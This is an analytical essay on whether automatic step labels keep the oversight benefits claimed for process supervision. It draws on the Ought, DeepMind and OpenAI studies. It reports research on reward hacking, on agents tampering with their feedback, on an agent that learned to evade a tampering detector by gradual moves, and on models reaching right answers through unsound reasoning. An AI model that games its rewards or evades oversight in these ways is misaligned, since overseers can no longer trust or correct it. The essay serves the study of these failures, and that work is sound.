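# Whether automatic step labels keep the oversight benefits claimed for process supervision

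## The oversight argument and three ways to label a reasoning step

Process supervision trains language models by giving feedback on each step of their written reasoning. The main alternative, outcome supervision, gives feedback only on the final result. Researchers have compared the two mostly on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer and a person can read the steps. Early advocates of process supervision expected it to make models safer because it would reward reasoning that people had read and accepted. People wrote the step labels then, but automatic procedures now produce most of them, and it is not obvious that the safety argument still holds.

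### One solution, labelled twice

A *reasoning trace* is all the steps a model writes when solving a problem, up to and including the final answer. Researchers call the model in training the *policy* because it works as a rule for choosing the next step, given the problem and the steps so far. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a trace from one such policy at DeepMind. The problem is to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. The policy first multiplies 3 by 2 and gets 6 masks a day. It then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12, which is the correct final answer.

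An outcome label depends only on the final answer, 12, but applies to every step before it, including any that make no sense. For process labels, DeepMind had people find the first major mistake, then counted that step and all later ones as incorrect.

| Step | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | correct | correct |
| "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | correct | incorrect |
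| Final answer: 12 | correct | incorrect |

Each column can serve as training data for a *reward model*, a second model that scores the policy's work. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is correct. A *process reward model* (PRM) learns from step labels to score each step. Both can give a number after every step, but they estimate different probabilities:

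- ORM: P(the final answer will be correct | problem, steps so far)
- PRM: P(the steps so far are correct | problem, steps so far)

After the second step of the mask solution, the first probability is close to 1, because 12 is already written down, and the second should be close to 0. The first is closely related to what reinforcement-learning researchers call the *value* of a partial solution, which is the probability that a given model, continuing from there, reaches the correct answer. Value depends on which model continues, because a strong model may recover from a bad step and a weak one may fail even after a good step.

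The mask solution counts toward *trace error*, the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step. In grade-school arithmetic the two probabilities are often close, as DeepMind's experiment found, but their definitions don't require this.

### Selecting solutions and training the policy

Developers use reward models in two ways. One is *best-of-N* selection, in which they sample N solutions from a policy, score them all and keep the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy. A PRM scores each step, so developers have to choose how to combine the step scores into one score for the solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) multiplies the step probabilities, so steps scored 0.95, 0.2 and 0.9 give a solution score of about 0.17. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) takes the minimum, which is 0.2 for the same steps.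 With either method, one low step score gives the whole solution a low score.

The other use is reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a policy more likely to repeat whatever earned high reward. The policy therefore learns from the reward model's mistakes too. If a PRM overrates steps with a confident tone, best-of-N will sometimes pick a confident wrong solution from the N candidates, while reinforcement learning will teach the policy to write more such solutions. *Reward hacking* means earning high reward through behaviour the designers would not want.

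The safety argument is about what a model learns to do, so it applies to the second use, but some of the best-known results come from the first. Lightman and colleagues, for example, kept their solution-writing model fixed and deliberately left out reinforcement learning.

### The safety argument as its authors made it

The fullest early statement of the oversight argument is *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an April 2022 essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun. It explains why Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, had committed itself to process supervision. Stuhlmüller and Byun credit anything new in the essay mainly to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Jonathan Uesato, who went on to co-lead the DeepMind study later that year.

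Stuhlmüller and Byun place machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At the outcome end, a developer tunes the whole system until its results score well. At the process end, people divide a task into parts they understand and supervise the work on each part directly. One of their examples of justified trust in a process is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because they understood the plan and the modules, even though they had not watched similar telescopes unfold in space.

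The essay draws two benefits from this. The first is that models can be trained on tasks whose results arrive too late or never, such as thirty-year forecasts and most policy decisions, because a person can still judge whether a step of the reasoning is good. The second is safety. A developer who trains on outcomes has to measure them, and the available measures do not fully separate what seems good from what is good. As systems become more capable, more effort goes into scoring well on the measure, and if compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution is the easier route to a high score, some system will eventually take it. Uesato and colleagues make a similar point about tampering. When feedback is given on the individual action, the policy gains nothing from that action's later effects on the people who rate it.

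Ought also gave a warning that applies to automatic labels. Suppose a developer starts with a meaningful division of labour, then adjusts all the parts to improve one overall metric. The metric goes up, but the adjustment "messes with the meaning of the components", and soon nobody can interpret them in isolation. The essay's example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi. One of its three networks looks like a model of how the game unfolds, but training shaped all three together to maximise reward, so that network need not represent the game in a form a person could read.

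The worry about components also applies to reasoning steps. If a step is rewarded for helping produce the right final answer, the false statement "there are 2 days in a day" earns as much reward as a true one, provided 12 comes next.

Stuhlmüller and Byun expected a strong temptation to optimise for global metrics, and their remedy for it was rather thin. They imagined a process-based system with an internal evaluator that would reject any change that raised the overall score but made a component's role less clear. A reader objected under the post that the maintainers of a real system would have little reason to install such a rule, since they would face strong pressure to optimise for results. The later turn to answer-based step labels partly supports that objection. Another reader doubted the premise, arguing that if we know what outcome a system was optimised for, we can perhaps predict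 its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of hand-written lines. If so, scarce human attention should go into specifying the outcome. This objection is fair where the outcome is easy to specify, as in arithmetic, but much weaker for the long-range questions that Ought cared about most.

By 2023 two of the large developers had adopted the argument. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published that March, contains a version of it called process-oriented learning. Under this approach, experts would continue to understand the steps a system takes because each would have to "be justified to humans", and the system would not be rewarded for succeeding in "inscrutable or pernicious ways". Anthropic expected "humans or their proxies" to discourage deceptive or acquisitive steps, a phrase that already allows for automated graders.

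The best-known version of the argument appeared in OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, which announced the study by Lightman and colleagues on 31 May 2023. OpenAI wrote that process supervision directly trains a model to write a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, "endorsed by humans". It said outcome supervision might reward an unaligned process and was generally harder to scrutinise. The technical paper goes a little further, calling process supervision "inherently safer" and citing the Ought essay in support.

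Safety methods are often criticised for making AI systems perform worse, a loss called an *alignment tax*. OpenAI reported that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain". When reward models were used to pick one solution from many, the process-supervised model picked solutions with correct final answers more often than the outcome-supervised one, and its lead widened as the number of candidates grew. OpenAI said it was unknown how far this would generalise beyond mathematics.

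The experiment used reward models to choose among samples from a fixed model, so the sentence about directly training a model describes something a developer could do with such a reward model but that OpenAI had not measured. The tax also covers only accuracy. It excludes the cost of human labels, which turned out to be the cost developers were least willing to pay.

### Four claims that can fail separately

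These texts run together several things that a step reward is supposed to secure. It helps to pull them apart.

1. *Endorsement.* A step earns reward because an informed person would accept it on inspection.
2. *Outcome independence.* A step's reward does not depend on what the step later leads to, so the policy gains nothing by gaming the result.
3. *Auditability.* Someone can check the reason for a reward.
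4. *No answer key.* The method works on tasks where nobody has the correct result to hand.

The first is the main point of OpenAI's statement, and the third addresses OpenAI's complaint that outcome supervision is hard to scrutinise. The second and fourth are the two benefits in Ought's essay. A careful human grader who explains each mark and has never seen the answer provides all four, which is probably why the early texts seldom distinguish them. Other arrangements can easily provide some without the others.

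A program could reward a step whenever its multiplication is right. It would ignore what happens later, anyone could audit it, and it would need no answer key. It would therefore satisfy three of the four claims, but not the one about endorsement. For example, it would reward the second step of the mask solution, since 6 times 2 is 12.

Another example comes from the Ought essay, which describes a system that advises on business decisions. In its intermediate form, people pick out several actions that all look good in advance, and the final choice among them is based on predicted long-term metrics. Endorsement holds, at least in a weak form, because people have approved every action on the list. Outcome independence fails because the choice depends on a predicted outcome, and a policy trained on those choices would learn to favor actions that the predictor scores highly.

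Human graders may not judge the steps themselves either. Uesato and colleagues point out that a person rating intermediate steps may simply defer to the outcome. Graders could do this in both of the early studies, because DeepMind gave its annotators a reference solution and OpenAI gave its labellers the correct final answer. There were sensible reasons for providing these, but as a result neither study tested human step labels on problems where the graders weren't given the answer.

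Outcome independence also depends on how training assigns credit to steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for rewards that arrive after it, so a policy can learn to take a step for the sake of what follows even if no individual label takes later events into account. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, discusses this in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA* (2023), where he reconstructs a version of process-based supervision held by the writer and grantmaker Holden Karnofsky. In that version, a model may think for five hours in a way nobody can follow, provided that it cannot act on the world meanwhile. People then rate its proposal before anyone carries it out, and the rating updates only the thinking that led to that proposal. This gives outcome independence without requiring the thinking to be legible. Byrnes says he long misread the proposal as a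 limit on how much hidden computation happens between visible steps, a reading he thinks may fit Stuhlmüller and Byun, who did want to limit "black-box compute".

Byrnes also objects to the whole vocabulary of process and outcome. The written steps look like a process, but each one is itself the outcome of a computation that nobody sees. He says that calling such training process-based is "almost a shell game". Uesato and colleagues had already acknowledged that a written trace need not represent the model's internal reasoning. This limits what endorsement can show, because even the best human label certifies only the written step and not the computation that produced it.

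### Where step labels come from

In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues wrote that there was "no simple way to automate process supervision", so they hired people to label the steps. People who can follow advanced mathematics line by line are expensive, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) attributes the growing interest in automatic labels to that cost. In September 2025, *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* listed three mainstream sources of step labels, two of them automatic.

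For a *human label*, a person reads the problem and the steps so far and marks whether the step is acceptable. The standard collection is OpenAI's PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 of these labels.

To produce a *rollout label*, a model called the *completer* writes several continuations from the step, and a program counts how many reach the known answer. This method is also called Monte Carlo estimation. Wang and colleagues, who built their reward model on it, define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer".

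A *judge label* is a language model's assessment of whether a step is sound. In the vision-language study, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each step good, neutral or bad according to its logic, relevance and correctness.

The three kinds of label can differ on the second step of the mask solution. A human grader rejects the step. A completer that starts from "12 face masks every 2 days" only has to repeat the 12, so the rollout label would almost certainly be positive. The judge label could be positive or negative. A strict judge would reject the step for putting two days in a day, while a lenient one might treat that as a writing slip and pass the step because the arithmetic works. A PRM produces a score for each step, and the scores look alike whichever kind of label it was trained on.

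Rollout labels clearly weaken the fourth claim. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that methods of this family still depend on ground-truth outcomes, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes the rollout estimate as "anchored to the final target". The completer's success rate estimates the value of a partial solution, which is why Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, warn against confusing a process reward model with a value model. It is harder to say in advance whether judge labels weaken the claim too. A judge can work without an answer key, but its developers may have shown it the key or trained it to prefer verdicts that went along with right answers, in which case its labels still depend on the key.

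Automatic labels can still be useful. Lightman and colleagues attribute the accuracy gains of process supervision to credit assignment, because a step label shows where a solution went wrong, which a single mark on the final answer cannot do. Any label that usually identifies the right step should keep that advantage, regardless of its source. The safety claims also depend on why a step was rewarded, so human, rollout and judge labels each need to be assessed against the four claims.

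## DeepMind's 2022 experiment: outcome-trained reward models that tracked sound steps

In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues published the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision on problems written in ordinary language. A policy rewarded for correct answers still produced a good deal of bad reasoning in reaching them. More than half of that bad reasoning disappeared when the policy was instead rewarded with the scores of a reward model trained to predict correct answers, although nobody had labelled any steps for that model. This is the strongest early evidence that a reward derived from outcomes can favour sound steps, but the human ratings behind it are noisy.

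### Three training loops

The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers, so a program could check them by matching text. DeepMind made two starting policies from a language model with 70 billion parameters. It trained the *fine-tuned* policy to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K, which is a form of process supervision because the model learns from human steps. The *few-shot* policy was the original model with five worked examples in its prompt. The few-shot policy is the better test of what a model can learn from answers alone, since it had seen almost no human steps from the dataset.

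DeepMind then improved the policies by *expert iteration*. The policy generates many attempts, a selection rule picks good ones, the policy is trained to imitate them, and the cycle repeats. The three training loops differ in the selection rule.

- *Final-answer RL:* the policy writes 96 full solutions to a problem, and a program throws out those with the wrong answer.
- *ORM-RL:* the policy writes 96 full solutions, and the outcome reward model keeps the one it scores highest.
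- *PRM-RL:* the policy writes 96 candidates for the next step only. The process reward model picks one, and the policy continues from there until it gives an answer or has written 15 steps.

PRM-RL therefore treats each step as a separate episode. It selects a step by its PRM score at that moment, and nothing later affects whether the policy learns to imitate that step. The other two loops accept or reject whole solutions, so the policy also learns to copy bad steps in solutions that pass.

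To get human labels for the PRM, DeepMind tested 91 candidate annotators, accepted 21 and later dropped the work of four who disagreed too often with the others. That left 1,560 annotated solutions with 9,856 step labels, which was too little data to train a reward model from scratch, so DeepMind started from the trained ORM and adjusted it lightly using the human labels. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a PRM trained only on human labels would have done.

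### What the raters found

To measure trace error, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind took 200 problems that each model had answered correctly and had two people check the steps of each solution. The team looked only at correct answers because a program can easily filter out the wrong ones. For safety, they were more interested in the errors that get past such a filter.

The table gives trace error averaged over the two raters, followed by a range. The low end includes only solutions in which both raters found a mistake, and the high end includes those in which either did. At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote on the answer or a reward model selected the one to submit.

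| Starting policy | Reinforcement learning | Final choice | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | final answers | vote | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 23.5% |
| Fine-tuned | none | vote | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) | 22.3% |
| Few-shot | final answers | ORM | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| Few-shot | ORM | ORM | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuned | none | ORM | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 14.8% |
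| Fine-tuned | none | PRM | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) | 14.1% |
| Fine-tuned | ORM | ORM | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |
| Fine-tuned | PRM | PRM | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |

The top two rows show the appeal of outcome supervision. The few-shot policy trained on final answers was almost as accurate as the one trained on human solutions, and it used only one to four tokens of supervision per problem instead of hundreds. But its reasoning was worse, with a trace error of 19.8% compared with 11.4%.

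The most important comparison for the oversight argument is between two few-shot policies that both used an ORM to choose the final solution. DeepMind trained one on final answers and the other on the ORM's scores. The first had a trace error of 12.4%, and the second had 5.5%. (The paper's conclusion gives the higher figure as 12.7%, but its results table and main text have 12.4%.) Training on the ORM's scores also produced more correct answers than training on final answers, which is odd, since the ORM only estimates whether an answer is correct, while the program checks it exactly. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the program keeps any solution with the right answer, while the ORM gives higher scores to solutions that get there for the right reason.

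The rater ranges make this reduction less certain, because all of it comes from mistakes that only one of the two raters found. If we count only the mistakes that both found, trace error was 2.1% for the policy trained on final answers and 2.6% for the policy trained on the ORM. The raters agreed on 87% of solutions across the evaluation, but most solutions were fine, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. On the training data, where the raters had to find the first mistake, kappa was 0.915.

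Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference to the solutions. A solution with a wrong answer usually contains a clear mistake, whereas a flaw in one with a right answer can be subtle. In one of their five printed examples, a boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet it travels. The model divides 2 by 10 and writes that the boat takes on 0.2 litres "for every 10 feet" instead of every foot, but still reaches the correct total. Raters might disagree about whether that is a false step or a wording error. In another example, the annotator objected to a blank line in a solution that Uesato and colleagues would have accepted.

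The evidence for the ORM's effect is stronger when the ORM only selects solutions. For the fine-tuned policy, replacing the majority vote with the ORM cut trace error from 4.8% to 0.6% on the strict count and from 18.0% to 8.3% on the loose count. The best ORM-trained and PRM-trained systems, at 3.4% and 3.8%, are too close to rank.

### Why a model trained on answers might check steps

DeepMind also compared the ORM's predictions with human step labels and outcome labels on 913 steps from 162 solutions. The predictions agreed with the human labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels, the kind the ORM was trained on, 77% of the time.

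Part of that gap arises because outcome labels are assigned after the solution is finished. If a solution has two sound steps and then a mistake in the third that ruins the answer, the outcome label marks all three steps incorrect. At the first step there is no sign that a mistake is coming, so even an excellent predictor of the final outcome will rate that step correct, which matches the human label but not the outcome label it was trained on.

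Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem by also checking the last step alone, where the two labels can differ only when the answer is right and the reasoning is wrong. The ORM's scores still matched the human labels more closely, which suggests that it had learned to give lower scores to right answers reached through bad steps. The evidence is weak, because the 162 solutions probably included few such cases. The drop in trace error when the ORM selects solutions also supports this interpretation, because a model that checked only answers could not have distinguished sound from unsound reasoning among solutions with right answers.

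DeepMind's researchers explain this result by saying that recognising a sound step is easier for a reward model to learn than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the one given. They add that in mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer, so the soundness of the steps is a good guide to whether the final answer is correct.

A later theorem makes the second condition exact. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, consider a policy that earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let *p* be the share of its solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound solution reaches the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. Their training algorithm scores each solution by how far its reward lies above or below the average for that problem,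 divided by the standard deviation σ. With many samples, the expected scores are:

- sound reasoning: (1 − *p*)(α − β) / σ
- unsound reasoning: −*p*(α − β) / σ

If half the solutions are sound, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, the average reward is 0.6 and σ is about 0.49. Sound solutions then score +0.61 on average and unsound ones −0.61, so training makes sound reasoning more common. If β rises to 0.9, equal to α, training favours neither kind of reasoning. If β rises above α, training favours unsound reasoning.

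Wen and colleagues also used a model to judge the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter policy before and after final-answer training, and found that solutions with both a right answer and sound reasoning became easier to obtain. But the theorem concerns averages, and an unsound solution that reaches the right answer receives the same reward as a sound one. This may be why final-answer RL did not reduce trace error in DeepMind's fine-tuned policy. Final-answer error fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while trace error went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a change within the noise.

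### Harder problems and stronger models

Uesato and colleagues expected process and outcome feedback to agree more closely in mathematics than in other domains, where bad behaviour may help a system score well. For example, manipulating users may raise the satisfaction they report. In the terms of the theorem, β can exceed α. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) train step judges on answers alone. They also expect the effect to weaken where steps only loosely determine success.

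Even within mathematics, the link between correct answers and sound steps looks weaker on harder problems than it did on grade-school ones. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students read solutions to competition problems by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained on outcomes. The models answered 117 of 146 problems correctly, but the readers found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of those answers. For problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, none of the 13 correct answers had sound reasoning. This standard is stricter than DeepMind's, since an unjustified guess counts as a flaw even if everything written is true, so the roughly 50% rate of flawed reasoning can't be compared directly with DeepMind's 5% trace error. The results still show that a model can often reach the correct answer to a hard problem without a valid argument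 for it.

Sometimes the model may remember the answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a small model trained on outcomes produced some solutions that go through invalid steps and then suddenly reach the correct result. When they made the model answer the same problems without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with these "miracle steps", against 63% of the problems where the reasoning was flawed in other ways. They think memorisation from pretraining probably contributes. A model that already has the answer can reach it despite bad steps, so β is high, and final-answer training rewards the shortcut.

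Newer models also write much longer traces, in which they try different approaches, catch mistakes and backtrack. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped how the steps depend on one another in 1,260 traces and found that most of the reasoning models' erroneous steps play no part in deriving the final answer. DeepMind's labelling rule marks every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, even if the model later corrects that mistake. Outcome-based training gives an ORM less incentive to penalise wrong steps that do not harm the answer.

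The other half of DeepMind's explanation, that checking steps was easier than finding the answer, also fits newer models less well. It was plausible in 2022 because the fine-tuned policy got 41% of the problems wrong when it wrote a single solution. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine reasoning models that solved at least 94.7% of their problems. It gave them solutions with correct answers but damaged reasoning, such as shuffled steps or a missing essential step. Claude Fable 5 did best and caught 83.4% of the flawed solutions, while GPT-5 caught 51.6%. The models often solved the problem themselves and then looked for their own answer in the solution.

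In open-weight models, Sun and colleagues replaced the internal activations produced by a valid answer with those produced by an invalid one. This frequently flipped the verdict, so the answer was influencing the models' judgement of the reasoning. Process reward models failed in similar ways. Some of these failures are open to dispute, since a solution with a missing step may be terse rather than wrong, and human graders did little better than chance on such solutions. Still, once a model can easily find the answer, checking the answer is easier than checking the reasoning, and training on outcomes does little to encourage the model to check the reasoning.

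### The tampering argument and decoupled approval

The policies had nobody to manipulate in GSM8K, so the experiment couldn't test Uesato and colleagues' argument that feedback on individual actions removes the incentive to tamper. Their example was an assistant trained to maximise a user's total satisfaction, which might steer the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. They object that keeping outcome rewards and penalising tampering would address only the tampering people can detect, and it is hard to tell whether a system has influenced someone's preferences.

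*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) had already made this argument formally. It studies agents that learn from a supervisor's approval of individual actions and can corrupt that approval before it reaches them. Suppose one action presses a button that adds 10 to whatever rating comes next. In ordinary training, the agent presses the button and the rating it receives for doing so is 10 points too high. It learns to press the button, even though it looks no further ahead than the next rating.

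*Decoupled approval* separates the action the agent takes from the action the supervisor rates. In state *s*, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy π. It carries out one of them and asks for a rating of the other, the query *k*, and training changes only the probability of *k*. Write δ for the true rating of the query and *c* for the corruption caused by the action taken. The expected update is then:

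E[(δ + *c*) ∇log π(*k*|*s*)] = E[δ ∇log π(*k*|*s*)] + E[*c*] · E[∇log π(*k*|*s*)]

The term ∇log π(*k*|*s*) is the direction of change that makes query *k* more likely. Its average over all queries is zero because probabilities sum to one, so making some queries more likely makes others less likely. The corruption term is therefore zero. Pressing the button still adds 10 points to whichever query the agent happened to draw, but on average this doesn't favour any query.

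The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the rating of every query. The paper calls this assumption too strong for many real settings, because an action might specifically raise its own rating. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is good. The proof also assumes that the supervisor's approval is accurate and already accounts for long-term consequences.

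They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks encodes the agent's feedback, so the agent can falsify it by pushing a block. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes. Agents that learned only from immediate approval of each action tampered in 18% or 26%, depending on the learning algorithm, and decoupling lowered these rates to 6% and 12%. Even an agent whose rewards came through a channel it couldn't touch disturbed the blocks enough to count as tampering in 6% of episodes. Most of the reduction came from approving actions one at a time, an idea that Google DeepMind's MONA method later developed, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

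The researchers also trained a detector to penalise tampering. The agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes. This result supports the objection to relying on detection, although the simulation is a mild test of tampering in general. *REALab* (2020), the companion paper on the environment, lists as a limitation that the blocks are less closely connected to the task than people are in real work.

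### Step ratings that depend on outcomes

In the apple experiment, a network rated the agent's actions without any human approval. The network had learned from true rewards to predict the agent's future score, and it rated each action by its predicted score minus the average for all available actions. The agent received this feedback at every step and gained little by tampering with it, but the feedback consisted entirely of predicted outcomes, so the agent could still benefit from any action the network overrated. Feedback can therefore protect against tampering without being independent of outcomes or ensuring that a person endorses the agent's actions.

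*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) distinguishes the kind of reward model from the kind of supervision behind its data, because developers can use data that records only outcomes to train a model that scores steps. The form of the feedback can therefore obscure the kind of supervision.

Human step labels can also depend on outcomes, and not only because a rater who has the answer may defer to it. Uesato and colleagues' instructions to annotators defined a major mistake as a step that expressed incorrect information, or one after which it was no longer "possible to reach the correct solution without undoing that step". A rater can judge the first criterion from the problem and the steps so far, but the second requires looking ahead to the answer. A step with correct arithmetic fails the second test if it commits the solution to a plan that can't work. PRM-RL gave a step no credit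 for what came after it, but the human labels behind its scores already partly reflected where the step would lead.

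## OpenAI's PRM800K: what human step labels certified

OpenAI's labelling rules required labellers to look ahead less than DeepMind's did. A step in the wrong direction could still earn the top mark if the problem wasn't immediately obvious, because OpenAI wanted models to learn to recover from failed attempts. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, is the usual human baseline for automatic step labels. People read every labelled step in it, but correct answers still influenced which solutions they read, what they knew when they judged them and how OpenAI measured success.

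### The labelling task

Lightman and colleagues used problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems considerably harder than those in GSM8K. A version of GPT-4, fine-tuned to put each step on its own line, wrote the solutions. Contractors then gave each step one of three labels:

- *Neutral:* the step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any computation in it is easy to verify.
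- *Positive:* the step meets the conditions for neutral and also makes progress towards the solution.
- *Negative:* everything else.

The instructions for the main phase of the project named the labels Great, Okay and Bad. A Great step should take a labeller no more than about 30 seconds to verify. Labellers could look up a theorem with a quick web search, but if checking a step took pencil and paper, they were to mark it Bad for being poorly explained, even if it was true. Okay covered remarks that a person might make without adding anything, such as "Great job!"

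One example in the instructions asks for the solutions of *x*² + *x* = 0. The model rewrites the equation as *x*(*x* + 1) = 0, then divides by *x*, on the condition that *x* is not 0, to get *x* + 1 = 0. This step is Great or perhaps Okay, since nothing in it is false. The answer, *x* = −1, is Bad because it is presented as the full solution even though the case where *x* is 0 was never considered. A label based on whether steps lead to a correct answer would probably have marked down the division as well, since a model that has set aside *x* = 0 may well not return to it.

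A positive label therefore certified that a step was true, easy to check and a sensible thing to try, which is close to the meaning of endorsement in the oversight argument. Neutral labels are less clear. The paper's main text says a neutral step may be "subtly misleading", or technically valid but a poor suggestion, which is hard to reconcile with the definition in the appendix. OpenAI counted neutral steps as acceptable in its headline result. Counting them as unacceptable would have lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the choice hardly mattered for finding right answers, but it matters more if the label is supposed to mean that a person approved of the step.

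Labellers stopped at the first negative step. In one published record, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The labeller marked the first two steps neutral because they only state a plan. The third step gives 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000, and the labeller marked it negative. The later steps are mostly true statements about 20!, but they have no labels. Under the rule Uesato and colleagues used, they would all have counted as incorrect.

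OpenAI had two reasons for stopping at the first mistake. Without an answer key, a person has to look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct, so the step labels add little work. Stopping there also kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple, because the step labels on a wrong solution add only the location of its first mistake. Other researchers adopted the rule, sometimes with less qualified annotators. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) used annotators with no expertise in the subject for four of its five tasks.

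To join the main phase, labellers had to label 30 test questions and agree with OpenAI's researchers at least 75% of the time. OpenAI mixed further test questions into each round of work and removed labellers whose work slipped too far in quality. The project produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After discarding the test questions and unfinished work, OpenAI had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

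### How correct answers influenced the labels

OpenAI did not show labellers a worked solution, because it might have biased them towards one way of solving the problem. It did show them the correct final answer, which could help them clear up their own misunderstandings. But in the example above, a labeller who sees 40,000 as the correct answer and 320,000 as the model's answer knows before reading any steps that the solution contains a mistake.

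Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested how knowing the correct answer affects step checking. Eight language models looked for errors in 237 solutions to very hard physics questions, with and without the correct answer. When a solution's final answer was wrong, knowing the correct one raised the share of flawed solutions the models caught by 30 percentage points. When the final answer was right but the reasoning was flawed, the share caught fell by 8 points, which was within the margin of error, though only 24 solutions were of this kind.

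The researchers then gave seven of the models a wrong answer and told them it was correct. The share of sound solutions that the models flagged was 58 percentage points higher than when they had the true answer, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. People may be harder to mislead than these models, and OpenAI's labellers generally had true answers. Still, a labeller who knows that a solution's answer is wrong has a reason to find fault with some step, and may check less carefully when the answer is right.

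The answer key also determined which solutions labellers saw. In a pilot phase, which produced about 5% of the data, labellers rated several alternatives for each step and could write their own. They spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions, so OpenAI changed the procedure. In each of ten rounds, GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem, the current process reward model ranked them, and labellers received the highest-ranked solutions that had wrong final answers. OpenAI retrained the reward model between rounds. These solutions were useful because the reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each.

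OpenAI could not afford to test this strategy with human labellers. In a simulation that used a model as the labeller, random selection needed about 2.6 times as much data as a similar strategy to reach the same performance. The strategy only works if a program can tell which final answers are wrong, so it could not choose which thirty-year forecasts a person should review, even though that person could judge the steps without an answer key.

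The strategy also gave labellers few chances to reject bad steps in solutions that reached the right answer, the cases that matter most to the safety argument. Only 13.2% of the solutions in the main phase ended correctly, compared with 85.1% in the pilot. Selecting for wrong answers excludes solutions like the face-mask one, which reaches the right answer after a nonsensical step. Labellers still marked many bad steps, and a reward model could learn from these to recognise similar steps in solutions with right answers.

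Each labelled solution has at most one rejected step, usually after several good ones, so 73.1% of the step labels are favourable. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) identifies this imbalance as one reason process reward models often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong.

### What 78.2% accuracy measured

OpenAI tested the finished PRM on 500 MATH problems it had kept out of training. For each problem, the PRM chose among as many as 1,860 solutions, and a program checked the final answer of the one it picked. The PRM's choice was right for 78.2% of the problems. The revised version of the paper by Lightman and colleagues gives 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for a majority vote. The PRM therefore led the ORM by 5.8 percentage points, or 29 problems. Its lead grew to 9.1 points on 234 questions from recent school and competition exams in mathematics, physics and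 chemistry, where the PRM was right 72.9% of the time and the ORM 63.8%.

On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the number of candidates grew, because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that it happens to score highly. The PRM's accuracy did not fall, which is a small sign of robustness.

All of these figures count right answers. Unlike DeepMind, OpenAI did not have people read the chosen solutions to measure trace error, so a solution with a nonsensical second step would have counted as a success if its final answer was right. The results show that human step labels made a reward model better at finding right answers, but not how often the reasoning behind those answers was sound.

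OpenAI also did not train a policy with this reward model, so the alignment benefit was argued for but not tested. When OpenAI's announcement appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the results were about capabilities and were relevant to safety only by analogy, which seems right.

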